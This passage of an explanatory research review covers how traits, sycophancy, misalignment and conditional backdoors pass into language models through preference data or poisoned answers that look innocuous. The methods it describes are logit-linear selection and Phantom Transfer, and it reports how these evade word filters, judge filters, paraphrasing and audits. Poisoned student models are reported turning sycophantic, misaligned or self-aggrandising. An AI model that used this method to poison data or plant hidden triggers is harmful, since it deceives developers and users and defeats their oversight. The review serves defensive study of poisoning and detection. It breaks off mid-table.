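Lists of numbers carry a preference only weakly from one model family to another. Ordinary questions and answers can also carry traits between families, and an attacker does not have to write any of them. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which picks out the examples in an existing dataset that together push a model toward a chosen trait. Someone could publish a "best of" version of a popular dataset in which every example is genuine and in English, and a model trained on it might start answering in Spanish.

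### Scoring the pairs

The method uses preference data, in which each example has a request p, a chosen answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The attacker writes a system prompt s that describes the trait. A teacher model then computes the log-probability of both answers, with and without that prompt. The teacher writes nothing here and only scores what is already in the dataset:

score = [log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

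The first bracket is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one with the trait prompt, and the second is the same lead without the prompt. A high score means the prompt widens the lead.

Suppose the prompt is an instruction to answer only in Spanish, and both answers are in English. Without the prompt, their log-probabilities are −40 and −42, a difference of 2. With it, both answers become much less likely, at −60 and −65, but the difference grows to 5. The score is the increase in that difference, 3, even though neither answer is in Spanish.

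Long answers can have larger scores simply because they have more tokens, so the method divides each score by the length of the answers. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides about the paper, the method then discards pairs with negative scores and keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores.

The student trains on those pairs, without the trait prompt, by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Its loss for each pair is

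−log σ(β(h⁺ − h⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h⁺ is the chosen answer's log-probability under the student minus its log-probability under the model the student started from, and h⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the student favors the chosen answer more than it did at the start. A smaller β lets the student move further from its starting point. The trait prompt is not part of this loss and affects the student only through the choice of pairs.

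### Why weak signals add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a claim about log-probabilities. They propose that each one is approximately the dot product of two vectors:

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ u(s) · v(p, r)

The vector u(s) depends only on the system prompt, and v(p, r) only on the request and answer. A table with a row for each system prompt and a column for each pair of request and answer would therefore be approximately low-rank, meaning that a limited number of dimensions can approximately reproduce all its entries. Shetty (2026), a coauthor of the paper, puts the number of dimensions at about 10,000 in the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*.

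Let d = u(s) − u(∅), where ∅ stands for no system prompt. Adding the trait prompt then changes an answer's log-probability by about d · v(p, r). For a preference pair, let x = v(p, r⁺) − v(p, r⁻). The pair's score, before the adjustment for length, is about d · x.

The next step concerns training. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly moves u(∅) and leaves the vectors for requests and answers nearly fixed. Preference training then pushes u(∅) roughly along the sum of the x vectors. The part of that push along the trait direction is

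d · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) = d · x₁ + d · x₂ + … + d · xₙ,

which is the sum of the pairs' scores. If the sum is large and positive, the student's behavior without a system prompt moves toward what it would have been with the trait prompt.

Each pair can be almost useless as evidence of the trait. Suppose the pairs' alignment with the trait averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 49% of them point the wrong way. Over 10,000 independent pairs, the signal adds up to 200 and the noise to about √10,000 = 100. Over 100 pairs, the signal would be only 2 and the noise about 10, which would hide it. Real pairs often share topics and styles, so their noise cancels more slowly than that of independent pairs.

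The same reasoning applies to the number lists. A teacher given an owl prompt will, on average, write lists that the prompt makes more probable, so the lists are aligned with the owl direction.

It also suggests why preference data might work better than ordinary examples with one answer each. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that single-answer datasets are often less diverse, and their examples may all push the model toward some other behavior. In the Spanish example, the prompt lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 20 and the rejected answer's by 23. Training on either English answer alone would push the model away from Spanish, but training it to prefer the chosen answer over the rejected one would push it toward Spanish.

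Shetty also presents a theorem for the case where the teacher is close to the model the student starts from. If the dot-product approximation and some further conditions hold, training on the selected pairs shifts the student's preferences between answers, and this shift correlates with the one the trait prompt would have caused. The theorem does not cover a teacher and student from different families.

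### The assumption that carries transfer

When the teacher and student are different models, the attacker computes the scores with the teacher's vectors, but the result of training depends on the student's. Syla and Li therefore also assume that the vectors v(p, r) are approximately the same across models.

Taken literally, this is a stronger condition than transfer needs. As in the rotation argument, changing the coordinates of all the u vectors and undoing the change in the v vectors would leave every probability the same. Transfer depends on whether pairs that score high under the teacher would also tend to score high under the student if it were given the same trait prompt.

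In principle, even slight agreement could be enough. Suppose both models' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The top tenth of pairs by teacher score average about 1.75 under the teacher and 1.75ρ under the student. A correlation of 0.1 would give a student average of 0.175, which over 10,000 independent pairs adds up to 1,750 against noise of about 100. A correlation of just over 0.01 would give the average of 0.02 used above. With zero correlation, the selected pairs would do no more than random ones, and with a negative correlation, they would push the student away from the trait.

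Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) provide the main evidence for the low-rank claim in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built tables for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 contexts as rows and 10,000 continuations as columns. For each pair, they recorded the model's scores for 50 likely next tokens. They then computed the tables' singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most tables.

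If α is above 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions can reach a given accuracy however large the table grows, while below 1/2 the number has to grow with the table. An untrained OLMo model with a billion parameters had an α of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training. But the 7-billion-parameter model's α was only 0.536. If that pattern continued in an unlimited table, doubling the number of dimensions would remove only about 5% of the remaining squared error, so the dot product may be a fairly rough approximation.

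Golowich and colleagues also found structure that different models share. In one model, the row for a context might be close to a weighted sum of the rows for other contexts, and such relations overlapped substantially between models. Within the billion-parameter OLMo model, many of the relations also held when the researchers replaced the continuations with randomly shuffled tokens. That helps explain how text with no connection to a prompt can still carry information about it.

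However, these relations are between contexts, so they involve the u vectors. Two models could have the same relations between system prompts and still differ in which answers a Spanish prompt favors. The evidence for shared v vectors is therefore indirect. Scoring the same preference pairs with both models and measuring the correlation between the scores would be a more direct test.

The result for number lists is evidence against the assumption. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a similarly biased Qwen model. If those vectors have roughly the same effect as a trait prompt, lists that were aligned with the trait in Qwen were aligned against it in OLMo. Models may be more alike in how they process ordinary language, since they learn it from similar text. This conjecture would explain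 why selected answers transfer better than numbers.

### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

Shetty describes three kinds of trait in the main experiments. The teacher model was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct, and the data was Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs, removed examples directly related to the trait, and trained several models on the rest.

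| Trait prompt | Examples removed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Love a given animal and mention it in everything | Any that mention the animal | Answers that mention the animal |
| Answer only in a given language | Any not in English | Answers in that language |
| Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Any directly related to the prompt | Answers that a judge model calls misaligned |

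The test for the first two traits used ten general-knowledge questions, none about animals or languages, with 100 answers to each. In one example, a trained model giving advice on personal budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a selected subset keeps its effect across models with different architectures, but the evidence varies by trait. The Stanford slides include results with other student models for the animal and evil-ruler traits, but their language results use only OLMo 2, as both teacher and student. The language result would be the most informative one to repeat across families because its data contains no examples of the behavior.

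The animal and language filters are easy to check, since a program can search for a word or detect a language. It is harder to define what counts as related to an evil ruler. Some of the remaining pairs might noticeably favor harsh or domineering answers, and a student could learn from those by ordinary imitation.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the experiment while developing a method for detecting such selections. Their teacher was an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs, or about 3%, for either sycophancy or misalignment. They then trained OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Rnj-1 and the teacher model itself on the selected pairs, using low-rank adapters and one pass through the data. For comparison, they trained students in the same way on 25,000 random pairs.

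The sycophancy test used 500 factual questions in which the user tentatively suggested an answer. The score was the model's accuracy when the suggestion was right minus its accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, so a model with 90% accuracy on correct suggestions and 60% on wrong ones would score 30 points. For misalignment, a judge model graded answers to 35 open-ended questions, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was harmful and reasonably coherent.

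Training on the selected pairs raised both traits above their levels in the original models and in students trained on random pairs, and the effect carried over to the other model families. The random pairs control well for the general effects of preference training. However, the selected pairs could still show the trait visibly, because the filters that Hu and colleagues describe concern duplicates and length, not the trait. Hu and colleagues also cut every answer to its first 20 tokens, where a model might say that the user is right. The sycophancy result is therefore good evidence that the effect of selected data transfers between families, but weaker evidence that the signal is hidden.

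Neither Shetty nor Hu and colleagues calculate how much of the teacher model's own gain the other families retained. All these experiments also used an OLMo teacher and data from Tulu 2.5. Another teacher might agree less with its students about which pairs favor a trait, and another dataset might offer less to select from.

### When every pair leans the same way

Preference data can also carry a trait between families without anyone selecting it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published the model at each stage of its training. The researchers asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the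 time after.

In nearly half of the preference data (125,000 of 260,000 pairs), Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger Qwen model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training only on these pairs, OLMo gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below OLMo's rate before training.

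No open examples of the behavior were found in the full dataset. The behavior requires a conversation with more than one turn, and only 4% of the dataset consists of such conversations. A judge model rated 5.9% of the chosen answers as agreeing with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

The same recipe more than doubled the rate in Tülu 3 8B, which builds on Llama 3.1. So a difference between two Qwen models made models from two other families more sycophantic.

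Blank and colleagues then trained 15 OLMo students on answers from different pairs of Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the students may have learned a general difference between large and small models that includes sycophancy. Training on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which fits the idea that much of the signal lies in the difference between the two answers.

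Logit-linear selection added almost nothing on this data. Blank and colleagues chose the 25,000 Qwen pairs with the highest scores for sycophancy and compared them with 25,000 random ones. Across 24 students trained with variations on the original paper's settings, the selected pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3% over the random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference. When Blank and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 2.5, it worked as Aden-Ali and colleagues had reported, so the method was not the cause of the weak results.

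Blank and colleagues attribute this to a signal spread through the whole dataset. The low-rank account shows how that could happen. If the pairs' alignment with sycophancy averages 0.5 and varies between pairs by only 0.05, the best tenth averages about 0.59, hardly more than a random sample. If the average is zero with the same variation, the best tenth averages only 0.09, but a random sample averages about zero. Selection thus makes the most difference in a varied dataset like Tulu 2.5, where pairs that lean toward a trait normally cancel out pairs that lean away from it.

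## Phantom Transfer, poisoned text that works across model families

In Phantom Transfer, a method that Draganov and colleagues developed from the number-list experiments, a teacher model writes new answers, whereas logit-linear selection chooses among existing ones. The new answers are short and look ordinary, but when models from several families train on them, those models come to favor whatever the teacher was told to admire.

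### How the poisoned data is made

Draganov and colleagues started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 requests, such as naming the capital of Spain or writing a poem. The teacher model that answered them was either Google's Gemma 3 (12B) or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its system prompt told it to admire Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and to let that show in its answers. The teacher also had to use as few words as possible, which gave the data an innocent purpose and left little room for open praise.

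Two filters then removed references to the target. The first discarded answers that contained its name or any of a long list of related terms. The second used a judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, that was told how the attack worked. It rated every remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target, and one rating above zero was enough to discard the answer. When the target was the United Kingdom, one answer that passed both filters defined an API as "A software intermediary."

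The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 (12B) and OLMo 2 (13B). Control students trained on answers that the same teachers wrote without the hidden instruction. The researchers then asked each student, in about 50 wordings, to name its favorite religion, president, historical leader or country, and counted how often it named the target.

This measure is narrow and does not show whether a student would slip praise of Reagan into an essay or slant a summary of tax policy, which an attacker would probably care about more. But the students had learned more than to repeat a name. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favorite leader in 36% of answers after training on Gemma 3's clean data, and in none after training on Gemma 3's pro-Stalin data.

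The method can also change what a model claims about itself. Llama 3.1 8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers after training on 5,000 examples written for that purpose, compared with 16% after clean training. For claims to be smarter than people or other models, the rates were 100% and 10%.

### Results for each teacher and student

The table gives the share of answers that named the target. No control student named it more than 2% of the time.

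| Teacher | Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 | Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
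| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

(The paper gives an average of 51% for all 32 runs, but that is the average for the 16 runs with Gemma 3's data. The average for all 32 is 44%.)

Averaged over the four targets, Gemma 3's data produced a success rate of about 52% on Gemma 3 itself, 56% on GPT-4.1, 63% on GPT-4.1 Mini and 32% on OLMo 2. Both GPT models therefore retained more than 100% of the effect, and OLMo 2 retained about 62%. By comparison, a Llama student trained on Qwen's number lists probably retained less than a tenth.

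GPT-4.1's data lost more of its effect on other models. It averaged 70% on GPT-4.1 but only 35% on OLMo 2, 31% on GPT-4.1 Mini and 14% on Gemma 3, so it kept between a fifth and a half of its effect. It worked better than Gemma 3's data on GPT-4.1, but much less well on GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemma 3. Sharing a base model therefore still seems to help, although the attack does not require it. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data failed on every student, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt that persona.

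The Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 students were trained on 20,000 of Gemma 3's answers. Their success rates were 6 to 96% for Reagan and 12 to 40% for Catholicism, compared with 0% for the controls.

Success also depends heavily on the target. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 30 datasets, each praising a different public figure, and Gemma 3 models of three sizes were trained on them. The average gain was 7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9 for the 12-billion and 14 for the 27-billion. A few figures account for most of these gains. Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela gained 38 to 58 points in every model, while Pablo Picasso and George Orwell gained nothing. The baseline was the model before this training, so some of the gains may come from training on short answers of any kind.

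Mixing answers from two teacher models did not stop the attack. When GPT-4.1 Mini trained on answers half from Gemma 3 and half from GPT-4.1, it named the United Kingdom 44% of the time, Catholicism 44% and Reagan 22%, compared with 0% for the control. Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers had mostly stopped the transfer with number lists.

### Variation between runs

Each figure in the table comes from one training run and about 50 answers. Sampling error alone can move a rate near 50% by 14 points in either direction, and differences between training runs add to that.

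One of the paper's controls shows how large the variation can be. As a baseline for the defenses, Draganov and colleagues removed a random tenth of Gemma 3's data and trained the students again. OLMo 2's rate rose from 2% to 35% for Stalin and from 10% to 32% for the United Kingdom. Removing a tenth of the poisoned data should not strengthen its effect, so most of the increase is probably due to chance.

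The researchers ran each condition only once because of the cost, so the ranking of students for a given target could easily change in a second run. The averages are more reliable than the individual results, and the gap between poisoned and clean students is far too large to be chance.

Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma 3 model on the published pro-Catholic data. The model named Catholicism 54% of the time with a rank-8 adapter, the rank Draganov and colleagues used for their open models. The rate fell to 26% with a rank-256 adapter and 14% with full fine-tuning. These are also single runs, but full fine-tuning gave the weakest transfer for all three targets they tested.

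### Open-ended questions and the share of poison

Open-ended requests, such as writing a poem, give a teacher more freedom in its answer than narrow ones, such as naming the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. Draganov and colleagues had a model score every Alpaca request by how many different answers would be acceptable, then trained Gemma 3 on sets of 5,000 pro-Catholic answers, each from one part of the range. The success rate was above 50% with answers to the most open-ended requests and below 20% with answers to requests in the middle of the range.

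Adding poisoned answers to narrow factual questions still worked better than adding the same number of clean examples. Either those answers carry a little of the sentiment, or they are neutral and the clean examples weaken the attack. A reader of the researchers' post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026) argued for the second explanation, but the experiment cannot show which is right.

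Phantom Transfer's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For the overt backdoors described earlier, by contrast, a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough regardless of the amount of clean text.

Another reader suggested that the trigger explains the difference. In the toy model of a backdoor, log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt, clean examples lack the trigger, so they lower a but don't change b. Phantom Transfer in its plain form has no trigger, so its poisoned examples raise a while clean examples lower it, and the outcome depends on the balance between them.

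### Filters and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a developer could clean the data before training. They tried two filters, each in a basic and an informed version. The first looked for unusually frequent words, and its informed version compared the data with a clean copy from the same teacher. The second used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, and in the informed version the judge was given the target and the method. They also tested a defense in which GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer.

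None of the filters flagged more than 6% of Gemma 3's poisoned examples. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so the poisoned data hardly stood out. The same filters worked against other attacks, and both caught every example in a dataset with an overt trigger word.

The judge's detection rate is low partly because the defender used GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that had already removed every answer in which it detected any sign of the target. Feng and colleagues tried a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the pro-Catholic data. They listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", which appeared in about one example in 200. Gemini rejected about half of a sample of those examples and 2% of the others. They then had the same teacher write new data and filtered it with Gemini. Students trained on the filtered data named Catholicism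 about half as often, in one run.

The table gives the average success rate after each of the main defenses, over four students and four targets.

| Defense | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word filter, basic | 52% |
| Word filter, informed | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. It removed about a third of the effect on average and lowered the rate in 15 of 16 cases compared with random removal. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. The exception was the United Kingdom on the same model, where the rate rose from 36% to 52%, which sampling error could explain. Even so, a success rate of 36% is far from safe, and it shows that much of the signal does not depend on the exact wording.

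Four other filters screened for outliers among numerical representations of the examples. With each filter applied, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 30 to 82% of the time.

In theory, the strongest defense was a classifier trained on labeled examples of the same poison, which no real defender would have. It labeled each answer as clean or as poisoned for one of the four targets, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it left GPT-4.1 Mini at 56% for Reagan, 36% for the United Kingdom and 34% for Catholicism, but eliminated the effect for Stalin, the target the classifier detected best.

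Removing the visibly bad parts can also fail when the data are records of an AI agent's actions. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained models on records of agents behaving harmfully, and the models leaked information 24.9% of the time in a test scenario. Deleting every harmful action from the training records only lowered the rate to 24.6%, while training on records that were harmless from the start gave 15.5%. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread through the whole record.

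### A version with a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also made the sentiment conditional. They told Gemma 3 to admire Reagan while rewording the requests, then to admire Catholicism while answering them. They filtered out references to both, so nothing in the data openly links Reagan with religion, and mixed 25,000 of the filtered examples with 25,000 clean ones.

All four students named Catholicism as their favorite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, and unrelated words such as "jazz" had an even weaker one. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse backdoor, in which mentioning Catholicism was meant to trigger admiration for Reagan, worked much less well, so an attacker cannot count on any given pairing to work.

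### Audits after training

A developer can also examine the trained model. In the simplest and most successful audit, the auditor asked the model a few direct questions, such as what its favorite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the model. GPT-5 decided that something was wrong in 100% of evaluations of students trained on the plain pro-Reagan data, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma 3.

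Detecting that a model has a problem is easier than identifying the problem. GPT-5 identified it as slanted sentiment in 60% of evaluations for Gemma 3, 30% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo 2. The only control was a Gemma 3 model, so ordinary differences between families may have contributed to the verdicts on the other students. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten evaluations per student.

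Direct questions worked less well on models with the backdoor. GPT-5 flagged GPT-4.1 in 20% of evaluations, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10% and OLMo 2 in none, compared with 10% for the control. The backdoored Gemma 3 was an exception at 80%, but GPT-5 did not identify a backdoor in any of the models.

Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several turns, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Under the default settings, student models with the plain attack scored 6.2 to 7.8 on its ten-point scale for behavior that needs attention, and the control scored 6.4. Another audit supplied the opening words of an answer, such as a statement of loyalty, and let the model continue. It flagged the plain attack in 60% of evaluations for Gemma 3 and 100% for OLMo 2, but it also flagged the control in 40%.

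An ordinary ability test might also have raised suspicion. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma 3's clean data but 23 to 36% after training on its poisoned data. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. However, a developer would need a clean version of the data for comparison, since training a model to give very short answers could lower its score anyway.

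All these audits treat the model as a black box. Draganov and colleagues recommend also looking inside it, for example with the method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what the training data was about.

### Whether the transfer is subliminal

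Draganov and colleagues first described their method in the forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025). They conceded that it "isn't strictly subliminal", because the text keeps some associations with the target. For example, their pro-Stalin data repeatedly used the phrase "forging ahead". When asked for a color that suggests joy, the teacher model that admired Catholicism chose gold, and the one that admired the United Kingdom chose cornflower blue.

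Such associations would explain why the attack crosses families. One reader of the post argued that any model trained on human text can learn the link between tweed and Britain because it exists in the world, whereas a link between owls and certain numbers may exist only in one model's weights, so another model could not learn it. Draganov and colleagues thought the same process might still underlie both cases, with many tiny nudges adding up in one direction, but that in this attack the direction is the same for every model. One commenter preferred to call this attack's effect "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal" for effects that do not cross models.

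The students' mistakes fit this explanation. Some students trained on pro-Stalin data preferred Lenin, and some trained on pro-Catholic data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. Stricter filtering made these near misses more common, as one would expect if the remaining text pointed to a general theme rather than one name.

A reader can also sometimes guess the target from the data. Someone reported in the comments on the post that they gave Claude Opus 4.5 an explanation of the method and 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, with the most obvious examples removed. Claude correctly guessed the United Kingdom and New York City (a target in the early experiments), answered Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers asked Claude only whether the data might be poisoned, without explaining the method, it identified one of the three targets they tried.

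Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found a more systematic trace. They used a small text encoder to turn each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, subtracted the vector for a clean model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then ranked several hundred candidate terms by their closeness to that average. When they had clean answers from the same teacher, a term related to the target was among the nearest 20 for 97% of datasets, with false alarms in 7% of comparisons. With clean answers from other models only, they found a related term for 57% of datasets, with false alarms in 11% of comparisons.

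As in logit-linear selection, slants too slight to notice in one answer add up over thousands of answers. Jürß and Liò's method often finds only the general topic, such as religion, and they tested it only on entirely poisoned data.

They also found that teachers express the same sentiment through different vocabulary. GPT-4.1's pro-British data was close to "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma 3's was close to "antiques" and "vintage". Students from other families learned from both, so a student does not need to share its teacher's associations with Britain as long as it can recognize them.

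Feng and colleagues cite two other investigations, by Casademunt and colleagues and by Conmy, who also attribute the transfer between models to faint traces of meaning. The evidence for this view is now fairly strong, though nobody has shown that removing all such traces would stop the attack.

### The failed test with steering vectors

One result is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. In the number-list experiments, students still acquired the trait when a steering vector replaced the teacher's system prompt. Draganov and colleagues tried the same replacement with Phantom Transfer. They computed a vector from a small Gemma 3 model's activations on 500 requests, steered the model with it while it answered 10,000 requests, and did not filter the answers.

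The resulting text referred to its target far more overtly than the usual poisoned text. When asked why someone would visit a zoo, the model steered towards Catholicism mentioned "God's creation". But students trained on such data rarely named the target. Even when the researchers counted closely related answers, such as any form of Christianity, the success rate stayed below 20% in most settings and never exceeded 26%. Using a larger teacher or steering at other layers did not help.

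Open references did not transfer the preference better than faint associations, though they should have if faint associations are enough. Perhaps the vector captured a religious tone rather than a preference for a religion, so the students learned to write piously without learning which religion to name as their favorite. The comparison was also uneven, since the main experiments used up to five times as many examples. A fairer test would have the same teacher answer the same 10,000 requests under the hidden instruction, also without filtering. If those answers transferred the preference well, the vector would be the problem, but if they also failed, open references might be a worse way to teach a preference than faint ones.

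## Whether models converge on shared representations

Phantom Transfer seems to work because models from different developers have learned similar associations between words and topics. A broader claim, known as representational convergence, is that separately trained models come to organize data internally in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version, proposing that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data, objective or type of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to text and images.

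Convergence would help an artifact transfer only if models came to share what that artifact depends on, which is very different for a raw steering vector than for a poisoned answer about tweed.

### Two similarity scores

Two models' activations may have different widths and unrelated axes, so comparing them number by number is not very informative. Researchers instead compare how each model relates the same inputs to one another.

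Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table K for each model. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the model's activations for inputs i and j, after subtracting the average activation. With tables K_A and K_B,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

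Mutual nearest neighbors uses less information. For each input, it takes the k inputs with the closest activations in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 5, and three of the five sentences closest to a sentence about owls are the same in both models. The overlap for that sentence is 3/5, or 0.6. Angell and colleagues divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists, which is seven here, giving 0.43. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

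Rotating all of one model's activations leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so the owl sentence keeps the same five neighbors, its overlap stays at 0.6, and CKA doesn't change. Two models could score 1 on both neighbor overlap and CKA without sharing a single axis. A steering vector copied from one to the other would then point in an unrelated direction. A CKA of 1 means that some rotation and change of scale would match the two sets of activations, but an experimenter would still have to find them.

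*Hidden in Memory* (2026) illustrates why the map between models matters. It describes classifiers that read a model's activations to detect malicious instructions to store something in an AI agent's memory. With a fitted rotation between two models' activations, a classifier made for one model ranked a poisoned example above a clean one in the other 74 to 85% of the time. Matching the models by the directions in which their activations varied most gave 48 to 54%, about the same as guessing, because those were not the directions the classifier needed.

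### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of image tasks placed largely the same photographs close together in their representations, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model received each image, and the language model received its caption. The two models agreed more when the image's nearest neighbors in the vision model matched the caption's nearest neighbors in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and more detailed captions also increased agreement.

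Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together. The dot product it learns for observations a and b is, up to a constant,

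log(P(a | b) / P(a)).

If umbrellas appear in 1% of all scenes but 10% of rainy ones, the value for umbrella and rain is log 10, or about 2.3. If words and images were one-to-one records of the same events, a learner trained on either would arrive at the same table of values.

Real captions and images are not one-to-one records. Huh and colleagues mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Even if they were one-to-one, the learners would share only a table of dot products. That table does not determine the axes, so the argument gives no reason to expect shared coordinates.

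The highest agreement between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average they shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether it counts as strong alignment.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider activations raise the CKA expected by chance. The chance level for neighbor overlap doesn't depend on width, because it is k / (m − 1), where k is the number of neighbors compared and m is the number of inputs. Depth also matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more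 pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that captions no longer matched their images, and recomputed the score many times. They took the highest score over all layers in each shuffle too. If c is the threshold that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the score is below c. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

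Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations also matched much less closely on the distances to neighbors than on which inputs were neighbors. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that models converge on local neighborhoods rather than on a complete shared geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

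In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself could have removed the trend. If the inputs are paired at random, the expected CKA is

√(P_A × P_B) / (m − 1),

where P is the effective number of dimensions along which a layer's activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with 100 effective dimensions would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 would score about 0.39. The threshold for the highest score over all layers is close to the largest of these chance levels, which may belong to a different pair of layers from the one with the highest real score. If that threshold grows faster with model size than the real score does, a rising trend can turn into a falling one.

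Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
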